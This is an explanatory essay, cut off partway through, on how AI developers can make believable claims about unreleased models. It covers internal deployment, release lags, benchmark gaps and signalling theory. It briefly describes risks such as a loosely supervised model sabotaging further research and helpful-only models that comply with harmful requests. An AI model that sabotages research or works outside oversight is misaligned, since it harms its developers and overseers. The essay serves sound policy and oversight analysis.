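# How frontier AI developers can credibly show outsiders what their unreleased models can do

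## What do developers know about their unreleased models that outsiders do not?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. They always have models that the public cannot use: versions saved partway through training, finished models still being tested, and models they may never sell. Anyone can learn what a public model does by running it, but outsiders depend almost entirely on the developer for information about an unreleased one. The developer can gain by exaggerating what the model can do or by keeping quiet about it.

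What outsiders don't know about unreleased models matters because a powerful AI model, unlike most products, can be dangerous before customers get it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the non-profit evaluator METR, explains how. Thieves can steal the model from the developer's computers, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model that works for the developer with little supervision may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging further research. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside power plants, and drug companies send their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing. But most duties of AI developers begin only when a system goes to outside users, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out.

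Taylor (2026), who set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models, says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to verify AI systems has to keep pace with the systems themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk about auditing companies' claims about risk, because companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A developer that wants outsiders to believe it has to make a specific claim, and what it can claim depends on what it knows at each point in a model's life.

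### From pretraining to release

One example of an unreleased model is Astra, which OpenAI discussed publicly in August 2026 while still preparing it. Work on such a model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. During these weeks or months, the company knows the size of the network, the data, the chips, the cost, and how the prediction error has fallen from day to day. It can also test any saved version. Outsiders usually do not know that the run exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the things a rival could learn from a disclosure.

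Further training, or post-training, turns this predictor of text into something useful. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire for AI companies, OpenAI describes aligning its models to human preferences at this stage. Developers also reward models for solving problems in mathematics and programming. One pretrained model can yield several finished ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which companies keep for research while they sell a version that refuses. A member of the public who asks the released version for help with a cyberattack learns only that it refuses, not what the helpful-only version could have done.

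Developers test their models while still training them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that further evaluations had convinced the company that it was. According to OpenAI, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had the model and the raw results throughout, but readers of the August post knew only that Astra might be at the Critical level and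 had no way to test it.

Developers also learn things their tests missed when employees start using the model for their own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July, when limited staff use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of its model Claude Mythos Preview before opening it widely to staff, and later reported that the model had made them on average four times as productive. Outsiders learn of such findings when the company decides to publish them. Kwon and Casper note that outsiders can also learn about a public product from user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage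 and scrutiny by competitors. None of these sources are available while only staff use a model, a stage that often lasts for months.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Outsiders in general can run their own experiments on a model only once it is externally deployed, and even then they see little of how the company decided to release it. For example, outsiders learned only through testimony in Musk v. Altman that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked to delay models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

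A developer knows far more about its unreleased model than anyone outside, but it can still be honestly wrong about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes monitoring after release among the sources for the company's risk assessments, and an unreleased model has no such record.

### What a test score measures

Most claims about what a model can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-Bench Pro consists of long software-engineering problems, and RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report results on both for the models they use internally. They warn that the most capable models may score close to the maximum, in which case the benchmarks cannot show how much more the models can do.

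Training compute is a cruder figure. It measures the effort put into training a model as the total number of arithmetic operations used. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for every token (a short piece of text), with two to run the network forward and four to work out how to adjust it. A network of 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total does not reflect how skilfully the developer used those operations, or include the computing time that the finished model uses when it answers.

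Charnock and colleagues note that more of that second kind of computing time can raise a model's effective ability far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Stix and colleagues refer to AI "systems" because prompts and the databases that a model can search also strongly affect what it can do. A model may fail a programming task when it has one attempt and cannot run code, but solve the same task when it can run the code, read the error message and try again fifty times. A score therefore measures a model together with its tools and computing time. OpenAI included such a condition in its finding about Astra: "with the right tools and access".

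Elicitation is the name for the prompting, tools, further training and computing time that a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. This is a promise about effort, since no test can show that a better prompt does not exist. Weak elicitation also errs in a known direction: it makes a model look less able than it is. (A model can look more able than it is if the test answers leaked into its training data, but that is a separate fault.)

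### Two meanings of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper define it in nearly the same way. Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's own research, development or operational infrastructure. They include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining the core systems.

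Some developers already use a public model to write their training code, or for work close to that. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Kwon and Casper's first example of internal deployment is Claude Code, which Anthropic offers to the public and which its staff can also connect to the company's private code.

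The public model in this example clearly counts under the privileged-tasks definition. It seems not to count under the exclusive definition, and a regulator who adopted that wording could overlook a model that is helping to build its successor. However, the exclusive definition, which comes from Stix and colleagues, applies to systems rather than bare models. It can therefore cover a public model with access to the developer's code and computing cluster, because no customer has that system. It still doesn't cover an engineer who writes training code with the ordinary product, set up as any customer might set it up, although the code may be just as consequential.

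The privileged-tasks definition also has a gap. Kwon and Casper count Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post and watch every video to match users with content as a high-stakes internal use. This is a developer's own work and could have large effects, but it does not appear to fit any of the tasks Charnock and colleagues list.

It is most useful to distinguish internal deployment from unreleased models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it too. An unreleased model is one the public cannot use, whether or not staff use it. Charnock and colleagues also recommend the separate term "unreleased", and say the most advanced of these models may be especially hard to assess. For someone worried about sabotage or accidents inside a company, the relevant category is internal deployment. Developers have a harder time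 getting outsiders to believe claims about unreleased models, because customers can't discover misstatements by trying the model, as they can with a public one.

### What a developer might claim, and to whom

A developer makes a lower-bound claim when it says it can get a model it has to score at least x using an elicitation method it knows. One success proves the claim. In 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the company did not mean to release the model for months. An outsider who has the solutions can mark them. The outsider would still need to establish whether the model produced them unaided, but that question concerns only one event.

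An upper-bound claim is that S(m, e) is at most x for every model m that the developer holds and every elicitation e within a stated budget of tools, further training and computing time. No single demonstration can establish that. The claim fails if the developer has left a model off the list or if the testers, even in good faith, did not find the prompt or tool that would have brought out more capability. It also goes out of date quickly because, as Kwon and Casper observe, companies can alter internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect.

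A developer might instead state the size of its capability gap, which is the best internal score minus the best public score on a given date. Showing that the gap is at least ten points requires a lower bound on one internal model's score and thorough testing of the public models. Showing that it is at most ten points is far harder, because it requires an upper bound on every model the developer has. The testing conditions also have to match. If an internal model scores 80 with a hundred attempts at each problem and the public model scores 60 with one attempt, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the model. Claims about the rate of progress, which compare scores at two dates, have the same problem, because testers who have become better at elicitation between those dates will record progress even if the model has not improved.

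Different audiences need different claims, and governments have the most use for an upper bound on what a company's models can do. A security agency wants to know whether any model the company has could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Proof that one of them is good at mathematics would not answer that question. AI Frontiers describes American policymakers as "flying blind", unable to track capabilities inside companies or verify protections against theft.

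A lower bound on what a model can do is sometimes enough for the public. METR argues that people have a right to understand what is going on, so that they can prepare or have a say, and gives the example of image generators. Someone who knows that a model can produce a convincing photograph of any scene will be warier of photographs. But a lower bound would not tell that person whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

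Investors want to know how far a developer is ahead of its competitors and how fast it is progressing. Stix and colleagues suggest that revenue from selling access may one day be small compared with what a developer could gain by using its best models itself. If they are right, part of a developer's value lies in models that its shareholders cannot inspect.

A developer's rivals also read its public statements. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals could infer a developer's research strategy from figures on its computing resources, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push them to speed up their own automation of research. METR argues for openness but concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft.

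## How far ahead of public models have internal models been?

Developers seldom publish the dates needed to answer this question, but in a handful of cases a company has mentioned the day its staff began using a model or the month it finished training one. Such dates give the release lag, the time between a model's first wide use inside the developer and its public release. Estimating the capability gap requires more assumptions.

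Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, that developers usually use a model internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. AI Frontiers puts the period at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The cases with known dates fit both descriptions, but there are very few of them.

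### Five dated cases

The oldest example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, according to its system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the release to 14 March 2023, about seven months later.

Epoch AI also gives two dates for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Staff must have had some version before December, so the true lag was probably longer. However, the model released in April may not have been identical to the one shown in December.

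OpenAI announced its olympiad model's gold-medal result in July 2025. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who made the announcement, said the company did not plan to release any model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. When OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August, it therefore had an unreleased model that was better at mathematics. It is hard to say when, or whether, the public got the olympiad model, because a later product can use the same methods without being the same network.

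Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff first used an early version on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour alignment review. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, which agrees with the "at least six weeks" that Maheshwari and colleagues give. It did not put the model on general sale, and gave access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz names OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, as one earlier model that its developer at first withheld from the public altogether.

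On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that they have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of these lifted and is available only to trusted partners. Anthropic describes its staff using Mythos 5 before the release, so internal use began before June, but no reliable start date is available.

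| Model | Training ended or staff use began | Announced | Released to the public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of training |
| o3 | No reliable date | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days from announcement |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | No reliable date | July 2025 | No reliable date | Unknown |
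| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use began 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | No general release | 42 days to announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 | No reliable date | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |

None of the five rows gives both the date a model entered wide staff use and the date of its general release, so none shows a complete release lag. The closest substitute is how long the public waited for abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which was 105 days, from 24 February to the release of Fable 5.

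Even then the public got only some of these abilities. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, and only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. So in June the public still had a much weaker model for cybersecurity than Anthropic's staff had been using in the spring. The lag for a single model can therefore vary by ability, from fifteen weeks for essay writing to an open-ended period for breaking into computers.

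Release dates also differ by region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and found that the companies sometimes released new models later in the EU and UK, or not at all. Calculating the lag from the US launch date therefore understates it for some people in those places.

### When the clock should start

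The seven months for GPT-4 and the six weeks for Mythos Preview measure different intervals. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of training to a public release, while the Mythos Preview figure runs from when staff got access to an announcement. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that lags have fallen sharply.

The end of training is a poor starting point for measuring how long a developer has had a model before its release. Pretraining finishes on a fairly definite day, but post-training can go on for a long time and produces a series of saved versions, any of which the developer could call finished. Anthropic's staff began with an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas most of Anthropic's published results come from the final one, so training seems to have continued after staff started using the model. If so, counting from the end of training would miss weeks of real use. If a model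 instead sat idle after training while the company prepared its tests, the same count would overstate how long it had been in use.

The first use by anybody at all has the opposite fault, since a few researchers try out saved versions throughout training.

The day when most employees gain access is a better choice. From then on, the model can do company work on a large scale, and many more people can misuse it. Many employees also know the date, so it would be risky for the company to state a false one. Developers already treat wide access as a decision, and Anthropic timed its alignment review to come just before it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, recommended evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The institute had also surveyed companies on whether outside safety tests came before or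 after "broad internal deployment". One answered before, one after and one partly before. They could hardly have answered without knowing roughly when broad deployment happened.

Wide internal access is the right date from which to measure a lag, but a developer's best model may exist well before then. If a developer confined its strongest model to a team of thirty people, that date would never arrive. OpenAI's olympiad model may be such a case. Wei called it an experimental research model, and it is not clear that most of the company ever used it.

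### From months to ability

A three-month lag means little unless one knows how much models improve in that time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmark results into one score, offers a way to convert a lag in months into a difference in capability. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, with benchmarks as the questions and models as the candidates. The method can score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks, though with wider error bars.

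Epoch AI estimates that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the internal frontier rises at a steady rate r and every model is released after a lag L, the gap is r × L. At 14 points a year, a three-month lag gives a gap of 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points. At twice that rate, the gap is 7 points. The doubled rate matches METR's estimate that Anthropic's recent progress has been about twice as fast as before, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported.

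A constant lag can thus hide a growing gap when progress speeds up, which is when outsiders most need to see it. Suppose that the lag is three months and that progress inside the company suddenly doubles, from 14 points a year to 28. The public keeps receiving models that date from before the change, so the public trend continues at 14 points a year. The gap grows from 3.5 points to 4.7 after one month, 5.8 after two and 7 after three, when the public trend begins to steepen. Throughout those three months, an outsider who multiplied the published growth rate by the known lag would still estimate the gap at 3.5 points.

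Gaps of this size are also small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Errors in two scores from the same calculation may partly cancel when the scores are compared, but a three-point difference between two models is still weak evidence that one is more capable.

### A check against open models

No outsider can test the formula on internal models directly, but Epoch AI has measured a similar pair of quantities for models that anyone can examine. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading companies' closed models in much the way that public models trail internal ones. Epoch AI found in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average, and 8 points lower (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points).

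At 14 points a year, a four-month lead should be worth 4.7 points. The measured lead was 8 points, which corresponds to 24 points a year. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found a lead of three months and about 7 points, or 28 points a year. These comparisons suggest that multiplying the lead time by 14 points a year underestimates the lead in points by roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that progress comes in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is between the closed models GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Kimi K2.6 therefore came five months after the first closed model with a higher score. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, making the gap 7.8 points. The closed frontier's rise since Gemini 3 Pro accounts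 for 5.9 of those points, a rate of almost exactly 14 points a year. The other 1.9 points are Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6, which the five-month figure leaves out because it counts only the time since a better closed model appeared.

Internal models also improve in steps, and Mythos Preview was a large step. Anthropic scored it on its own version of the index, which draws on many private benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude model on sale at the time, about 153. Anthropic had previously taken roughly six months to gain about 8 points. At 14 points a year, the formula predicts a gap of 1.6 points for a lag of 42 days and 4 points for a lag of 105 days.

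The 8-point figure is approximate because someone read it off a graph by eye. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, that the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large, and that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level precisely. The score is also for the finished model, and the early version that staff received on 24 February may have been weaker. The figure compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also public in late February and scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale. If the two scales were alike, the lead over the best public model would have been less than 7 points.

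Still, 7 points is much more than 1.6. A reasonable guess for the capability gap in spring 2026 is 3 to 8 points. It would be near 3 if progress is smooth and the lag is about three months, and near 8 if a company has just made a jump.

The comparison with open models also suggests that benchmark gaps understate differences in practice. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and concluded that public benchmarks significantly underestimate the gap. This bias may matter less between two models from the same company, which probably tunes both to the same public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so an average over many subjects can understate the lag in the one that most worries a government. Epoch AI also notes that its comparison omits unreleased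 closed models, so it probably understates how far open models are behind the true frontier.

### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

Competition is the main reason developers release their models. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven large developers and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. A company that holds back a finished model may find that a rival releases an equally good one before the company has earned anything from its own. These figures measure how often companies release models and don't directly measure how old the models are at release. A developer could release a new model every month and still keep each one internal for six months first.

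Developers also have a financial reason to release their best products quickly, since a delay loses some of the revenue that would have paid for the next one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold, and points out that more revenue means more money for computing power.

Several things lengthen the gap, and safety work is the best documented. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic recalled saying in April that it hoped to offer all its users abilities like those of Mythos Preview once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Developing those safeguards accounts for part of the fifteen weeks before Fable 5. AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that such a delay could be an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws before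 attackers get anything similar. Anthropic's programme for software maintainers follows this idea closely.

Cost can also delay a model's release. A developer may be willing to use hours of computing time on each problem for a small team of researchers, but few customers would pay for that. The developer then has good reason to wait for a smaller or more efficient version.

Security matters because rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, a practice called distillation. Fable 5 has safeguards meant to detect such attempts. If a developer keeps a model internal, rivals have no answers from it to train on.

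The last reason, the value of private use, is likely to grow. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research, and cites a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and uses internally but does not sell. A more recent sign is that Fable 5's safeguards also pass requests about frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems, to an Opus model. Anthropic says it does this to avoid speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Whatever the motive, customers who want to build a frontier model get weaker help than Fable 5 could provide without these safeguards, even though it is a public model.

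These forces seem unlikely to cancel out. Customers pay for general ability, so competition should keep the lag in it to a few months. Developers have more reasons to delay releasing abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, and they lose less by waiting. So the lag that outsiders can most easily measure is probably shorter than the one that matters most for safety.

### What staff have said

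Employees and executives have sometimes addressed the question directly. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. This may well have been true, since OpenAI had released GPT-4o, its best general model, to free users the month before.

Statements of this kind go out of date quickly. Epoch AI scores o3, which OpenAI presented in December 2024, at 147.3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.4. The 18-point difference exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI was by then also selling an earlier reasoning model, o1. Even so, Murati's June statement was no longer a reliable guide in December. By contrast, Wei's July 2025 remark about the olympiad model implied that the public would remain months behind in at least one subject. The two statements could both be correct,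 since they concern different dates and different abilities.

Claims that a new internal model is astonishing also deserve some suspicion. During the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to after three months' work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question further with the respondents.

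An early report from an excited employee is therefore weak evidence of a large gap. An executive's assurance that the gap is small is not much better, because the company benefits if regulators believe it. A statement becomes useful when it includes a date and a measurable ability, as Wei's did.

### The models that are missing from the record

A release lag can be computed only for released models, which biases any average. Suppose a company builds ten models, releases eight after two months each, and still holds the other two after nine months. The average lag of the released models is two months. For all ten it is at least (8 × 2 + 2 × 9) / 10 = 3.4 months, and it rises with every month that the last two remain unreleased. The median is two months in both cases, so it is a safer figure to quote, but it doesn't show how long the company has held the two unreleased models, which are the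 ones a regulator would most like to know about.

The bias is worse for recent years. Developers have probably already released every model from 2022 that they ever will, including those with long lags. Among models from the second half of 2026, only those with short lags can have appeared. A chart of lags by year would therefore tend to slope downwards even if developers' release practices had not changed.

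Mythos Preview would not appear in such a chart because it had no general release. Epoch AI's table includes AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system published in May 2026 and marked "Unreleased", but it has no ECI score. Outsiders at least know that these two systems exist, whereas the table cannot include a model that its developer never announced or sold.

Developers also choose which dates to publish. Anthropic gave the date staff got Mythos Preview while explaining a release decision that it called novel in several ways. Models that go through the ordinary process may well have different lags.

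Outsiders with access to internal models have seen more than they have published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access between 16 February and 16 March to the strongest internal models at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

Even public models' capabilities can be hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their test questions, or Anthropic's safeguards passed them to Opus 4.8. A low score for Fable 5 on such a test is therefore a poor guide to what the same weights can do inside Anthropic.

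### Predicting the next gap

The record supports some modest predictions. When a frontier developer releases a new flagship model, its staff have very likely been using some version of it for at least several weeks, and quite possibly for months. The company probably has something better in progress. An outsider with no other information could assume that public models trail internal ones in general ability by one to four months and 3 to 8 points, leaning towards the upper end when progress is speeding up.

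That range is a guess about a typical month, and a particular company could be further ahead. Anthropic's scores had followed a steady trend until Mythos Preview. On 23 February 2026, a careful forecaster with all the published data would have expected Anthropic's staff to have a model a few points ahead of the public ones, and could not have foreseen the jump of about 8 points the next day. The cybersecurity skills that led Anthropic to keep the model off general sale would have been even harder to predict.

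Past lags also depend on decisions that companies can reverse. Most of the record comes from a period when developers made their money by selling access to their best models. A developer that came to value a model more for doing research than as a product could stop releasing its best models, and outsiders could not predict that change from the average of earlier lags.

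## What makes a claim about an unreleased model believable?

A claim about an unreleased model is believable to the extent that the developer would have been less likely to make it if it were false. When Wei announced OpenAI's olympiad result, for example, readers had to consider what OpenAI would have said if it had no such model. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, salesmen and company managers. Their results apply well to lower-bound claims (that a model can do at least a certain amount) but badly to upper-bound claims (that it can do no more than a certain amount).

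### How far a claim should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a model with a certain ability, such as proving new theorems. The developer then announces that it has one. Perhaps 90% of developers with the ability would make this announcement, but so would 60% of those without it, because they are mistaken or want to impress someone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

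(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

Suppose the developer instead gives a demonstration that 80% of capable developers could produce but only 1% of incapable ones could. The probability that the developer is capable rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.007), or about 97%.

These percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups. Capable developers are 1.5 times as likely as incapable ones to make the announcement, and 80 times as likely to produce the demonstration. About eleven announcements would be as strong as one demonstration if they were independent, but announcements from the same company are not.

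The result also depends heavily on the 1%. If 10% of incapable developers could produce the demonstration, perhaps with secret help from mathematicians, the probability would reach only 77%. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore focus on ruling out other explanations, even if that makes the demonstration less spectacular.

If no demonstration appears, the probability falls to 8% on the same figures. But that assumes capable developers want to show what they have. If only 5% of them would do so, the absence of a demonstration barely lowers the probability, which stays at about 29%. Outsiders therefore have to consider developers' motives before treating the absence of a demonstration as evidence.

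### Motives to exaggerate and to play down

Investors pay more for a company that seems to be ahead. Researchers like to work with the strongest models, so a reputation for having them helps a company hire. A rival that believes it is far behind may also give up a line of work.

In one well-documented overstatement from October 2025, the OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake, which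 suggests that they had believed the claim. Wishful thinking makes false claims more common, as dishonesty does, and under Bayes' rule both weaken a claim as evidence in the same way.

Bloom could correct this claim because it was about specific problems whose solutions had been published. If Weil had said only that an internal model was doing original mathematics, Bloom would have had nothing to look up. False claims aimed at recruits or rivals are harder to document, perhaps because they also lack details that outsiders can check.

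Developers also have reasons to play their models down. Stricter rules may apply to more capable models, alarming news can turn the public against a company, and details can help competitors and thieves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may be an example. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and Anthropic also disclosed in the report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, which a company trying to calm its readers might have left out.

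Secrecy more often leads to omissions than to false statements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied heavily on unpublished evidence. Understatement to avoid public alarm is the hardest to document, because a company that did it would be unlikely to explain why.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who messages a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. A *Corrigendum*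 (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

A standard version of the model shows how much information is lost. Suppose that an investor has to guess an AI model's ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand, and that the developer always wants the guess to be 10 points too high. If the investor believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 to each, so the investor can't rely on them. But the words "low", for scores below 30, and "high", for scores above 30, can still be informative. An investor who hears "low" guesses 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" guesses 65. A developer whose AI model scores exactly 30 would like a guess of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Developers with lower scores do better with "low" and those with higher scores do better with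 "high", so neither group has a reason to lie.

The developer could honestly distinguish up to five intervals if its bias were 2 points, but the investor would learn nothing if the bias were 25 points or more. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that talk is more informative when the two sides want similar things. An executive who says that an internal model is "much better" may well be telling the truth, but an exact figure without evidence deserves no more trust than the vague phrase.

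Anthropic gave a figure of this kind when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had answered in the survey behind the figure, and how long they had spent on it. It also suggested that Anthropic should say so if the survey was low-effort, and publish precisely worded estimates from senior people such as Jared Kaplan. When a precise estimate is published, outsiders still have only the word of whoever gave it. But later events can prove it wrong, so that person has more to lose if it was careless or false.

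*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, studies situations in which a sender can lie but faces a penalty for it. For an AI developer, the penalty could come from laws against misleading investors or from losing a reputation for honesty.

### Costly signals

Some signals are convincing because only a capable sender would find them worth the cost. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer cannot tell less productive applicants, who are worth 1 to it, from more productive ones, who are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, because they find studying easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 they could get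 without studying. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so chooses to study. The employer can then tell them apart, even though in this example education makes no one more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works, because both groups would study if it were below 1 and neither would if it were above 2.

To make a claim about an unreleased model believable, a developer has to back it with something that would be harder to produce without a capable model. Fifty new theorems with correct proofs would qualify, because a developer with a capable model needs only computing time to produce them, while one without it would have to employ mathematicians for years. An expensive launch event would not, because a rich developer with a mediocre model can pay for one just as easily.

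Spence was describing people who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers, by contrast, make claims to the same audience every few months, so if outsiders catch one exaggerating, they may not believe its next claim. That risk deters exaggeration least when the claims are about models that the public will never see, because outsiders may never find out.

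CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023 and described four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs, such as investment in testing facilities, are built in from the start.
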